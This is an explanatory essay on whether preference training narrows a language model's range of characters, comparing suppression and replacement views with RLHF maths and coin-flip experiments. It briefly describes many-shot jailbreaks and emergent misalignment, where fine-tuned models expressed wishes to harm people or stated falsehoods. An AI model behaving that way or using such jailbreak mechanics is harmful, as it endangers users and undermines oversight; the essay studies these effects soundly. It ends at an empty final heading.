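# Loss of character range after preference training: has the network become the assistant?

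## Base models, chat models and what is meant by character range

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in a text. The models behind chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained in two stages. Pre-training on a very large body of books, web pages, code and forum threads produces a *base model*, which will continue almost any document in its own style. *Post-training*, which is all the training that follows, turns the base model into a *chat model*, which answers users in the voice of one helpful character, the *assistant*.

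A model's output becomes less varied during post-training. Ten answers from a chat model to the same open question tend to resemble one another more than ten continuations from its base model would. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, treat this as an established finding for summarisation, reasoning and open-ended writing, and examine where in training it happens. It is much less clear what happens to the many other speakers that a base model can imitate.

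### Why a text predictor needs many speakers

The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Pre-training adjusts the network to give the actual next token a higher probability, by minimising the sum of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over the training text. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again.

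The training text has a vast number of authors, and what comes next depends heavily on who is writing. For example, an invented text might begin, "The council voted last night to close the library, and I". A retired teacher writing to the local paper might continue with "have not slept since", a councillor's newsletter with "stand by that decision, painful as it was", and a teenager on a forum with "literally live there after school lol". The opening fits all three, so a good predictor gives some probability to each continuation. If the words "Letters to the editor" appear above the opening, the teenager becomes less likely. So although the objective doesn't mention people, the network has to work out from the text what sort of person is writing, and then what that person would say, to predict well.

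Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt began a story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David turns out to want the job himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. To produce that plot development, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know. A *character* here means a speaker or agent with recognisable traits, views and manner, which many researchers call a "persona".

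A base model can also play the assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's request and let the model continue the transcript. This produced a rudimentary chat model without any post-training. Marks and colleagues build on this result in their persona selection model, which treats the assistant as one of the characters learned in pre-training.

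### What each stage of post-training rewards

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to show the difference post-training makes. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops.

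Much of the recent research on narrowing uses the Olmo 3 family because the Allen Institute for AI, unlike most laboratories, discloses the details of its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Post-training then followed three stages that are now common.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, with the same kind of objective as in pre-training. The model therefore learns to write like whoever wrote the answers. For the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, Karouzos and colleagues count about 2.3 million examples, all written by two other language models.

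*Preference training* comes next. It makes preferred answers likelier, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) sets out the procedure that the company used for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following models. Human labellers compare outputs for the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which output the labellers would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. In the usual formulation training maximises

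$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and the second term is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference copy made before this stage.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and minimises

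$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

with $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one by more than the reference copy did. Both methods judge whole answers, where SFT works token by token, and both also teach the model what to avoid. In their standard form neither gives any credit for variety across answers. If one joke is slightly better than all the others, the best policy, apart from the pull of the reference copy, is to tell it every time.

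The last stage is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed rule that checks the answer. The rule may compare a mathematical result with the known solution, run a program against tests or count whether a reply has the requested number of paragraphs. A reply's voice raises the reward only if it helps to get the answer right.

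According to Lambert, SFT teaches format and the basics of following instructions, preference training mostly teaches style, and RLVR raises performance on checkable tasks. A character's voice is largely a matter of style, so preference training is the first likely cause to examine when a model loses voices. Developers' own descriptions don't settle whether it is the actual cause, which has to be tested. OpenAI said that InstructGPT's post-training used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data used in pre-training, and described the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. That fits the idea that post-training mostly selects among things the network has learned, though a small amount of training can still do a good deal of damage.

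The line between base and chat models has also become less clear. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into the last part of Olmo 3's base-model training to prepare for post-training. The base models have therefore seen many assistant-like answers before post-training starts, so comparing one with its chat version may understate the total change.

### Sampling, temperature and the chat template

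How varied a model looks depends partly on how a program draws from its probabilities. The main control is *temperature*. The network gives each token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At temperature $T=1$, a model samples from the probabilities that training produced. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. If two words have probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 99 and 1, and a temperature of 2 to 75 and 25. Many programs also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a total probability of, for example, 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues drew sixteen answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 with that cut-off, for base and post-trained models alike, although the recommended temperature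 for the base model is 1.0. Using the same settings keeps the comparison fair but makes every model's answers a little less varied than they need to be.

Researchers measure the resulting variety in several ways. *Entropy*, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures, in bits, how unpredictable the next token or the whole answer is. *Semantic diversity* is how much repeated answers to one prompt differ in meaning. To estimate it, researchers use a separate network to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then average the distances between the embeddings.

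The other setting that matters is the *chat template*, the special tokens that software puts around a user's words before a chat model receives them. These tokens mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn opens, and the model writes what comes after the last marker. Post-training uses this template, but researchers can remove it at test time. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compare the full template with a version whose markers are replaced by meaningless ones, a version with plain-text role labels, and the instruction alone. They suspect that the markers come to trigger habits learned in post-training. If so, a chat model tested inside its template will be at its most assistant-like.

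### Three senses of character range

*Character range* is how many distinct characters a model can voice, and how faithfully. People use the phrase to mean three different things, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

One is *default behaviour*, meaning who speaks when the prompt names no character or viewpoint. Given the sentence about the library, a base model may write as the teacher on one run and as the teenager on the next. A chat model may well reply as the assistant every time, with sympathy and a list of things the reader can do about library closures. By this standard, its range has shrunk to nearly one character.

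*Steerability* is how faithfully the model takes on a character or viewpoint when the prompt asks for it. If the same chat model is told to write the councillor's newsletter, it might produce one that any councillor would sign. It might instead make her oddly fair to her opponents and end on a hopeful note, which would suggest that it is still writing as the assistant.

A character may also survive in the network's internal representations. Even if a model never speaks as the teacher or the councillor, its internal activity could still distinguish the two and represent what each would believe. Researchers cannot determine this from the model's text alone, so they have to look inside the network.

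These can vary separately. A model can have narrow defaults and still respond very well to steering. It can also respond poorly to steering even though its representations are intact, because the prompt fails to activate them. A fluent performance on request does not show whether the network is voicing the councillor directly or voicing an assistant who is imitating one.

### How the narrowing came to notice

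Users of language models got the name *mode collapse* for this phenomenon in November 2022, from *Mysteries of mode collapse* by the pseudonymous researcher janus. The term means that a model's output is concentrated on a few of the possible answers. *Mysteries of mode collapse* compared two models that OpenAI then offered, the base model davinci and the instruction-following model text-davinci-002. Asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply each time, to the effect that there is no one answer, while davinci's replies varied widely. Text-davinci-002 often put more than 99 per cent of the probability on a single next token.

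janus found the same rigidity in material that the training data can hardly have covered, whereas a stock reply to questions that look controversial might simply reflect the training examples. In a story in the style of the forum 4chan, about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, the narrator kept walking out just as the plot got going. When prompted for random numbers between 0 and 100, davinci came fairly close to an even spread, which would have an entropy of 6.7 bits. Text-davinci-002 favoured particular numbers, usually 97, 33 or 42, and the probability of its most likely number ranged from about 10 to about 70 per cent. At 70 per cent, with the remainder spread evenly, the entropy is only 2.9 bits.

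Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent. The temperature formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, one token has a probability of 99 per cent, a sensible alternative has 0.95 per cent, and the last 0.05 per cent is split evenly among 50,000 unsuitable tokens. At 1.9, the sensible alternative rises only to about 2 per cent, while the unsuitable tokens rise to a combined 74 per cent. Editing the replies did not reliably change how they ended either. When janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue from there, it often returned to the same closing sentence, word for word.

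According to janus, a base model samples from many possible worlds that fit the prompt. On prompts where its outputs collapsed, text-davinci-002 looked to janus more like a coherent agent with a goal. But the collapse did not happen on every prompt. When text-davinci-002 was prompted to imitate a Python interpreter, its random numbers were more evenly distributed than davinci's, and a few varied examples in the prompt could also restore variety.

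The original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Within two weeks, janus withdrew that claim in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, having learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. In a footnote to its own announcement, OpenAI had said that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" method. It then described this method as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Jan Leike of OpenAI added that those outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. Human ratings had therefore still shaped the model, and if some of the earlier models had been trained with RLHF, fine-tuning may have copied their behaviour.

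The correction does not rule out RLHF as a cause either. janus also passes on an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model that the company had optimised too hard for positive sentiment and whose stories all ended up at wedding parties. But *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from March 2023, disputes that RLHF is especially responsible. janus also concedes in a footnote to the 2022 comparison that davinci was probably not the base model from which OpenAI made text-davinci-002. The comparison's examples are striking, but they come from one model whose base is uncertain, and almost all of them concern how much the output varies. Only the remark about a coherent agent concerns who is speaking.

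Post-training makes the assistant the network's default voice, and views differ on what happens to the base model's other characters. On the *suppression view*, they become unlikely by default, but the network can still voice them. On the *replacement view*, the assistant has become the source of everything the network writes, so other voices are either gone or only performed by the assistant. On the *variety view*, the measured narrowing is in the variety of output and does not show how many characters the network has.

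## The view that training suppresses other characters and leaves them intact

The suppression view rests on a distinction between a network and the characters it writes. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) call the network, together with the program that samples from it, a simulator and the characters simulacra, a framing they credit to janus. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and goals for as long as the text portrays it, but the simulator has none.

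Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate how a chat system plays characters. A user asks the system to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. The network has not settled on an object, and each answer only has to fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the system may name a different object that also fits all the answers. In the same way, they think, many characters fit the opening of a conversation, and each new sentence rules some out. They describe such a system as "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath.

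On this view, the assistant is one more simulacrum, and making it more likely need not remove the others. But Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and said it was unclear how reinforcement learning affected their account. They said the distinction between simulator and simulacra might start to break down. Marks and colleagues argue that the distinction largely survives post-training. They say the idea is not new and cite earlier versions by, among others, janus, Shanahan and colleagues, and the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in the essay *the void* (2025). One reader took from that essay the point that many possible characters would behave acceptably throughout training, and that the training data influence which of them the model ends up with.

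### Training episodes as evidence about the speaker

In the persona selection model, pre-training gives the network a probability distribution over characters. This includes many hypotheses about the AI assistant, which might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training episode pairs a request with a response and serves as evidence about the assistant. Hypotheses that predicted the response become more probable, and the rest become less so. According to Marks and colleagues, the result is still a distribution, which the prompt can shift further.

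Suppose the network initially assigns equal probability to a careful assistant and a careless one, and the careful one is twice as likely to give an answer that trainers reward. One such answer moves the odds to 2 to 1, and ten move them to 1,024 to 1. Training has then reduced the careless assistant's probability to about 0.1 per cent without erasing it.

This account makes sense of some odd experimental results. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code expressed a wish to harm people even when the conversation had nothing to do with code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, claimed that the United States had 38 states. Both results are natural if training episodes are evidence about the speaker. Someone who slips security holes into a program is more likely than average to be malicious, and someone who uses those bird names probably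 lives in the nineteenth century. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) found a "toxic persona" feature in a misaligned model, a pattern of internal activity that controlled the effect more strongly than any other. Marks and colleagues note that this feature is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training text. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore the model's good behaviour, so a character that post-training had made very unlikely was easy to bring back and then suppress again.

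It is disputable how much this supports the theory. A commenter on Marks and colleagues objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better, so if the trained model had stayed friendly, it would also have seemed to have inferred the speaker's character correctly. A co-author replied that the training examples inserted vulnerabilities for no apparent reason, which well-meaning programmers rarely do. The commenter was not persuaded, but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away. The commenter also asked for surprising predictions made in advance, which is a reasonable request that most of the theory's evidence does not meet.

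Marks and colleagues also give a reason to expect training to work by selection. A network that can already model thousands of agents can produce an assistant by adjusting that machinery, which is simpler than building a new agent from nothing. They compare this reuse to evolution, which turned one ancestral forelimb into wings, flippers and hands. A related argument is that post-training teaches little that is new, but they expect this argument to weaken as developers spend more on post-training.

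In the strictest version of this view, fine-tuning is conditioning in the sense of probability theory, so the tuned network predicts text exactly as the base model would if it had received more information about the author. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that developers could use fine-tuning, like prompting, to obtain such conditional predictions, but they were unsure whether this was the best way to think about RLHF. Marks and colleagues call the strict version "somewhat too strong" for the evidence. It is still worth working through because it is the only version that gives numerical predictions.

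### The optimum of reward with a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that without the KL penalty the best policy collapses onto the highest-scoring text even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

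where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $r(x,y)$ and put the result into the training objective. For any one prompt, the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Training cannot change the first term. The second term is at most zero and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the maximum is at $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats this proof and notes that it was already known from earlier work on control as inference.

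Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. This reading suits the suppression view because the exponential is never zero, so any text that the reference model could produce keeps some probability. Two texts with the same reward also keep their relative odds. If the teacher's letter was three times as likely as the teenager's post before training and the reward model scores them equally, it is still three times as likely afterward, however rare both have become.

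Suppose that the reference model answers a type of question as the assistant 5 per cent of the time and as other characters the rest of the time, that the assistant's answers earn 1 point more reward than any other character's, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. (Some writers use $\beta$ for the inverse, which would be 10.) Training multiplies the odds of an answer from the assistant by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Those odds rise from 5 to 95 to about 1,160 to 1, and the assistant's share of answers rises to 99.9 per cent. A user who sampled a hundred answers would probably conclude that the model had no other characters left.

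Now suppose the prompt is the masthead and first paragraph of the councillor's newsletter, and that this text favours other speakers over the assistant by 10,000 to 1, as four independent sentences would if each favoured them by 10 to 1. The assistant's odds fall to 0.116 to 1, a share of about 10 per cent, so other speakers write about nine newsletters in ten. In this example of the suppression view, a few sentences are enough to end the assistant's near-monopoly.

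The view also has to accept that, even with that prompt, the trained model writes as the assistant once in ten attempts, compared with about once in 190,000 for the reference model. The result is also very sensitive to $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the multiplier is $e^{20}$, and the trained model writes as the assistant 99.96 per cent of the time when given the same prompt. The councillor would then be mathematically intact but would almost never appear in practice.

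### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that the shift learned in training carries over unchanged to the new prompt. The formula applies to each prompt separately, and training pushes the model towards it only on the prompts that the developers used, which may not resemble a council newsletter. The multiplier for the newsletter depends on how the network generalises, which the formula doesn't determine. It could be close to 1 if the network has learned to be the assistant only in conversations, or it could be 22,000 or more. If users in the training data often asked for other voices and the reward model scored good imitations highly, training could even have made the model more likely to write as the councillor when asked.

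The example also assumes that reward depends only on who is speaking. A reward model scores the text itself, and it may well give a higher score to a mild councillor than to a harsh one. Suppose four out of five of her newsletters were harsh before training, and mild ones score 0.3 points higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of a mild newsletter are multiplied by $e^3$, or about 20, so roughly five in six are now mild. The prompt can still bring back a councillor, but she is now usually mild, and this follows from the same formula that was meant to show she would stay intact. This seems a more serious problem for the view than low probability, because a prompt that only identifies the speaker does nothing to correct it, though a prompt that also specifies her harshness might.

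Another difficulty is that the reference copy is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, not the base model. Supervised fine-tuning in its usual form has no penalty for moving away from the base model, and the later KL penalty can protect only what that stage has left. If fine-tuning on millions of assistant answers has already damaged the councillor, the KL penalty keeps the model close to the damaged version.

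Real training may also stop well short of the optimum. Korbak and colleagues treat choosing a target distribution and approximating it as separate problems, either of which can go wrong, and they note that networks of the given kind may be unable to represent the target exactly. They describe their account as preliminary, and it does not yet explain why average reward during RLHF rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

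### Text written without chat formatting

The persona selection model requires weaker assumptions than the worked example. In that model, post-training mainly changes how the network represents the assistant, and need not make the assistant a more likely author of a newspaper column. If so, the multiplier should be large inside the chat template and close to 1 outside it, and a chat model given plain text should continue it much as a base model would.

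Marks and colleagues report that this usually happens. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the template. The model closed a quotation mark and several brackets, then produced the metadata found at the end of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for mixing text with code, down to a Python version number. It had apparently treated the request as a string inside such a file. Occasionally the model stops responding as the assistant even within the template. When a user's entire message to Claude Opus 4.5 was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a placeholder that programmers use, the model replied with a long stretch of Python code that called Anthropic's own software.

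These examples illustrate the view well but are weak evidence for it. Marks and colleagues support their general claim, that such completions look very similar to a base model's, with the words "in our experience" and a single printed example. They give no count of prompts, no comparison with the base model on the same text and no blind rating of the results. They also say that their observations do little to settle how much of a model's behaviour the persona account explains. The notebook metadata has no speaker, so it shows that the network can still continue a document, which is necessary but far from sufficient for voicing a councillor. A stronger test would give both the trained model and the base model the openings of several hundred letters, forum posts and speeches, and measure how well each predicts the real continuations.

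Some results do not fit this view. When researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plain document headed as instructions for making anthrax, with the first step filled in, the model changed the subject every time. In a separate coin-flip experiment, the assistant's preferences also affected text the model wrote in the user's turn. Marks and colleagues suggest that some of the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes. If so, training could still work by selecting among characters, but it would not leave the other characters as they were.

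### What the view predicts

If training only suppresses other characters, evidence in the prompt should bring them back, and more evidence should bring them back further. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks along these lines. In these attacks, a user fills the prompt with examples of the assistant complying with harmful requests. On their account, enough examples provide evidence that the assistant complies with everything, and this evidence outweighs what the model learned in training.

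The strict version allows a more exact test. Researchers could measure how strongly several prompts favour the councillor over the assistant in the base model, and then in the chat model. If the strict version is right, training should have changed the odds by the same factor for every prompt, so a prompt that is a hundred times stronger than another in the base model should also be a hundred times stronger in the chat model. Without such a test, the view is too easy to defend, because its supporters can explain any failure to recover a voice by saying that the prompt was too weak.

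The recovered character should also be the one the base model had, with the same opinions, mistakes and lack of polish, and as much variation between attempts. A little further training should restore a lost voice much faster than a network that never had it could learn it. The representations that distinguished characters before post-training should still do so afterwards. As evidence of this, Marks and colleagues cite work on an "Assistant Axis", a direction in internal activity that also exists in base models.

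The strongest evidence against this view would be a consistent distortion across characters. If teachers, councillors and teenagers all became milder and more balanced after post-training, and stayed that way under long, specific prompts that worked on the base model, low probability could not explain the change. It would also count against the view if relearning a voice took as much data as learning it the first time, or if the assistant's preferences regularly determined what happened in documents where no assistant was speaking.

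## The view that the network has become the assistant

Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of Marks and colleagues' theory, describes the assistant after post-training as "still an enacted human-like persona". On the replacement view, the network is no longer only enacting a character.

The view has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the assistant is the only character left, and a user who asks for a councillor's newsletter gets the assistant imitating a councillor. In the weak form, the network can still produce the councillor as a separate character, but the assistant's preferences influence what she writes, as they do everything else the network produces. The weak form could be true of a network with thousands of characters, as long as none of them is independent of the assistant.

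### Who comes close to holding it

Hardly anyone defends the strong form of this view. *On the functional self of LLMs*, a research agenda from July 2025, describes something close to it as one of three possibilities. A model might have no consistent self, only personas. It might have acquired a self that differs from the assistant. Or it might have internalised the assistant so fully that the two are essentially identical. The agenda leans towards a separate self, partly because copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other drifted into talk of spiritual bliss, which is not how the assistant usually behaves. *Functional Self*, an update from February 2026, is more sceptical of a coherent separate self but still maintains that some behaviour does not fit the idea that "the model is the assistant". Other personas, or a collection of shallow habits, might produce that behaviour.

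Some writers come closer to endorsing the view. In 2025, janus described Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as a policy, meaning a system that chooses actions, rather than a simulator with a persona on top (cited in Nguyen, 2026, *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*). This description departs from janus's earlier simulator framing, which underlies the suppression view.

A commenter on Marks and colleagues argued that the distinction between assistant and network starts "breaking down" once reinforcement learning has made a model very different from a text predictor. The comment concerned a future stage of training in *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development that also suggests how this could happen. In the scenario, a base model has circuitry that can simulate any author, and its input comes from other circuitry that selects which author to simulate. Alignment training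 then hard-codes that input as a helpful chatbot. A co-author of the persona selection model replied that this part of the scenario agreed with their theory. The disagreement is therefore partly one of degree. The assistant has replaced the other characters if no prompt can change the input; otherwise, training has only suppressed them.

A middle position gives the assistant special status without requiring the other characters to be missing. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckman and Butlin interpret the persona selection model as the view that post-training keeps the whole repertoire of personas but makes the assistant a "privileged persona". *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) goes a little further and concludes that, to the extent that a model has a self, that self is the assistant.

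### The argument from training

The case that the network has become the assistant starts with the post-training loss, which in a standard set-up covers only the assistant's tokens and uses the user's words as context. Supervised fine-tuning alone can include millions of examples of this one speaker. If the model meanwhile becomes worse at writing as a teenager, the loss doesn't penalize this. All the characters share the same weights, so every adjustment made for the assistant can affect the rest. Developers also do more post-training than they used to.

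Each of these points is partly right. The speaker is always the assistant, but its answers can include stories, dialogues and letters that users asked for. Rewarding good ones gives the model practice in other voices, though only as the assistant would write them. The other characters also have some protection, because the KL penalty discourages drift on the training prompts and developers can mix ordinary pre-training text into later training to reduce forgetting.

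Experimental evidence supports the point about shared weights. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories in which one character helps another with a task, and body language hints at whether the helper enjoys it. In one version, the helper liked Latin and disliked botany. The assistant took on the helper's tastes, which extended to related tasks that were not in the stories. The replacement view needs traits to move in the opposite direction, from the assistant to other characters, which shared weights make plausible but do not guarantee.

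Marks and colleagues say that post-training "scaled up substantially" in 2025, without giving a figure. Their impression is that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide to behaviour that year. The essay *how does reinforcement learning affect models* argues that reinforcement learning optimises for whatever earns reward, whether or not any human-like character would do it, and notes that enough of this training can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read. This is a fair objection to the idea that training only selects among characters. It gives little support to the replacement view, however, because a strategy that resembles no character does not resemble the assistant either.

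### Does disuse mean loss?

The argument also assumes that a network loses the voices it does not practise. But weights do not fade with time. They change when a training step changes them. Suppose that a small step of size $\eta$ makes an assistant's answer $a$ more likely. To a first approximation, the log-probability of another character's text $t$ then changes by

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p(a)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log p(t),$$

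where $\theta$ stands for the weights and each gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that text more likely. If the two directions are unrelated, the product is about zero and the other character is unharmed, however rarely it speaks. If they agree, the character improves. Only if they conflict does training for the assistant damage it. (Many developers also shrink all the weights slightly at each step, which could erode an unused ability, but usually slowly.)

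So interference causes the loss, and disuse only leaves the damage unrepaired. The loss should also be uneven, because practice at clear, correct prose might help the network write the retired teacher's letter but make it worse at the teenager's lower-case slang.

There is little direct evidence on whether the network has become the assistant. *what would it mean if assistants are privileged*, an informal post, reports a test of whether two chat models could continue the user's side of a conversation. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B wrote as a human with ordinary questions and kept up a user's broken English, though it tidied it slightly. Google's Gemma 4 31B mostly failed. After "I have a problem. I", it repeated the word "own" endlessly, and after a similar opening it switched to the assistant's voice and offered to help. The post calls such a decline "vestigial regression" and speculates that Gemma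 had more intensive post-training.

The post gives only a few examples of this apparent loss and no comparison with base models. It also tests only one unusual position, the user's slot in the chat template. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) reports an experiment in which models played personas in a simulated forum and a classifier was trained to identify the persona from a post. Across 43 personas it was right 32.6 per cent of the time, against 2.3 per cent by chance. On posts by a Gemma model alone it reached 50.8 per cent, the highest figure reported for any model. The post and the paper may have used different versions of Gemma, and a classifier can identify a persona from its topics even if the voice is unconvincing. Still, Gemma models can evidently play many distinguishable characters when asked, even though they cannot continue a user's turn.

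Other results count against the strong form. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) notes that a persona may hardly appear by default yet be strong when a prompt requests it, and treats making it hard to elicit as a separate training goal. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that a chat model told to repeat one word many times eventually produced text resembling its pre-training data. Lu and colleagues, in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant's region of persona space. Together with the document-like completions that chat models produce without chat formatting, these results make it very unlikely that the assistant is the only character left.

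### The coin-flip experiment

The best evidence for the weak form comes from an experiment by Marks and colleagues. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means calculating the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, which ranked among the model's most preferred tasks in Anthropic's earlier tests. Tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply, which ranked among its least preferred. The message stops just before the user reports how the coin landed.

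The next word is part of the user's turn, and nothing in the message favours either side of the coin. A network that was only predicting the user should therefore write "heads" and "tails" about equally often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time, "tails" 1 per cent, and something else the rest of the time.

To check that this did not depend on one prompt, the researchers paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and assigned heads to each task in turn, which gave 50 variants. They rescaled the probabilities of heads and tails to add to 1. The post-trained model gave substantially higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task, while the base model typically stayed near 50 per cent. More generally, Marks and colleagues find that post-trained models strongly resist producing some kinds of extremely dangerous content even outside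 the assistant's turns.

Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that the network has internalised preferences that mirror the assistant's. This would support the replacement view most, since the network would have those preferences whichever character was speaking. The second is that the network has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the assistant would like. This fits the weak form, because the assistant's tastes would shape the plot, but the characters could keep their own views. The third is "persona leakage", in which the assistant's traits become more likely in all the network's characters or all its text. This is almost the same as the weak form, though they consider it compatible with their own theory, since the network would still have no goals of its own.

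### Replication and an open question

The original result came from one proprietary model. Nguyen repeated the test on Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 3, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. The test paired each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones, in every combination of task order and coin side, for a total of 400 prompts. Any general bias toward the word "heads" or the task mentioned first therefore cancels out.

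Base models stayed near an even split, apart from a mild tilt in the largest Qwen. Most post-trained models favoured the harmless task, but by very different amounts. Llama 3.1 8B split about 54 to 46, and Qwen 2.5 14B about 83 to 17. Nguyen reports that the tilt grows with model size within each family, although the value listed for Qwen 32B is slightly lower than the 14B model's. Gemma 3 4B leaned slightly towards the harmful task, and Nguyen has no explanation for this.

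When training changes the assistant's character, the predicted user changes with it. Nguyen tested versions of these models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, dangerous sports advice or risky financial advice. The users in that training data made ordinary, harmless requests, and only the assistant behaved badly. Yet in Llama 3.1 8B, the sports and financial versions now favoured the harmful task in the user's coin flip, and the medical version had no clear preference. The larger Qwen models still favoured the harmless task, but less strongly.

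The other result is a problem for the argument from training. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the tilt was absent after supervised fine-tuning and appeared at DPO. Olmo 3 32B Think went through the same stages but never acquired it. Nguyen points to the preference data, which compare chat answers for Instruct but contrast a strong reasoner's work with a weak one's for Think. If training a single speaker were enough to spread the assistant's preferences through the network, the Think model should have shown the tilt too. The tilt seems to depend more on what the trainers reward than on how exclusively they train one speaker.

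Nguyen concludes that the assistant influences text outside its own turns, but says the results do not show whether the character has spread or the predictor itself has changed. Both experiments compared harmless tasks with harmful ones, so the network may simply have learned to steer text away from danger, without a broader tendency to write what the assistant likes. Nguyen did find that the harmful tasks the assistant most disfavours tend to bias the coin flip most, with a pooled correlation of 0.62, but the severity of the harm could explain both the disfavour and the bias.

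*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a similar bias with harmless activities. When asked to pick one at random, a model tended to pick one it preferred and present the choice as random. The correlation between preference and choice was 0.53 when the model could consult a clock and 0.14 when it could flip a fair coin. But the assistant itself was choosing, possibly for what it took to be the user's benefit, so the result does not show that its preferences affect another speaker.

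### What the view predicts

The strong form predicts that prompts should fail to restore the base model's voices and that relearning them should be slow, the reverse of what the suppression view predicts. The weak form predicts a consistent tilt toward results the assistant would like. This tilt should appear in a coin flip between two people in a story, even with no assistant present, a case that Nguyen leaves to future work. It should also appear in a user's coin flip between Latin and botany if the model's assistant has learned to like Latin. If the flip between Latin and botany stayed fair, avoidance of harm would be the better explanation.

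Nguyen suggests testing models trained into distinct characters, to see whether the user's coin follows each character's preferences. Another useful test would be to put dozens of earlier coin flips, split evenly between heads and tails, into the prompt. On the suppression view, this evidence should push the probability of heads on the next flip back towards 50 per cent. If the tilt stayed as large as before, that would suggest a change in the predictor.

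### Why it matters for safety

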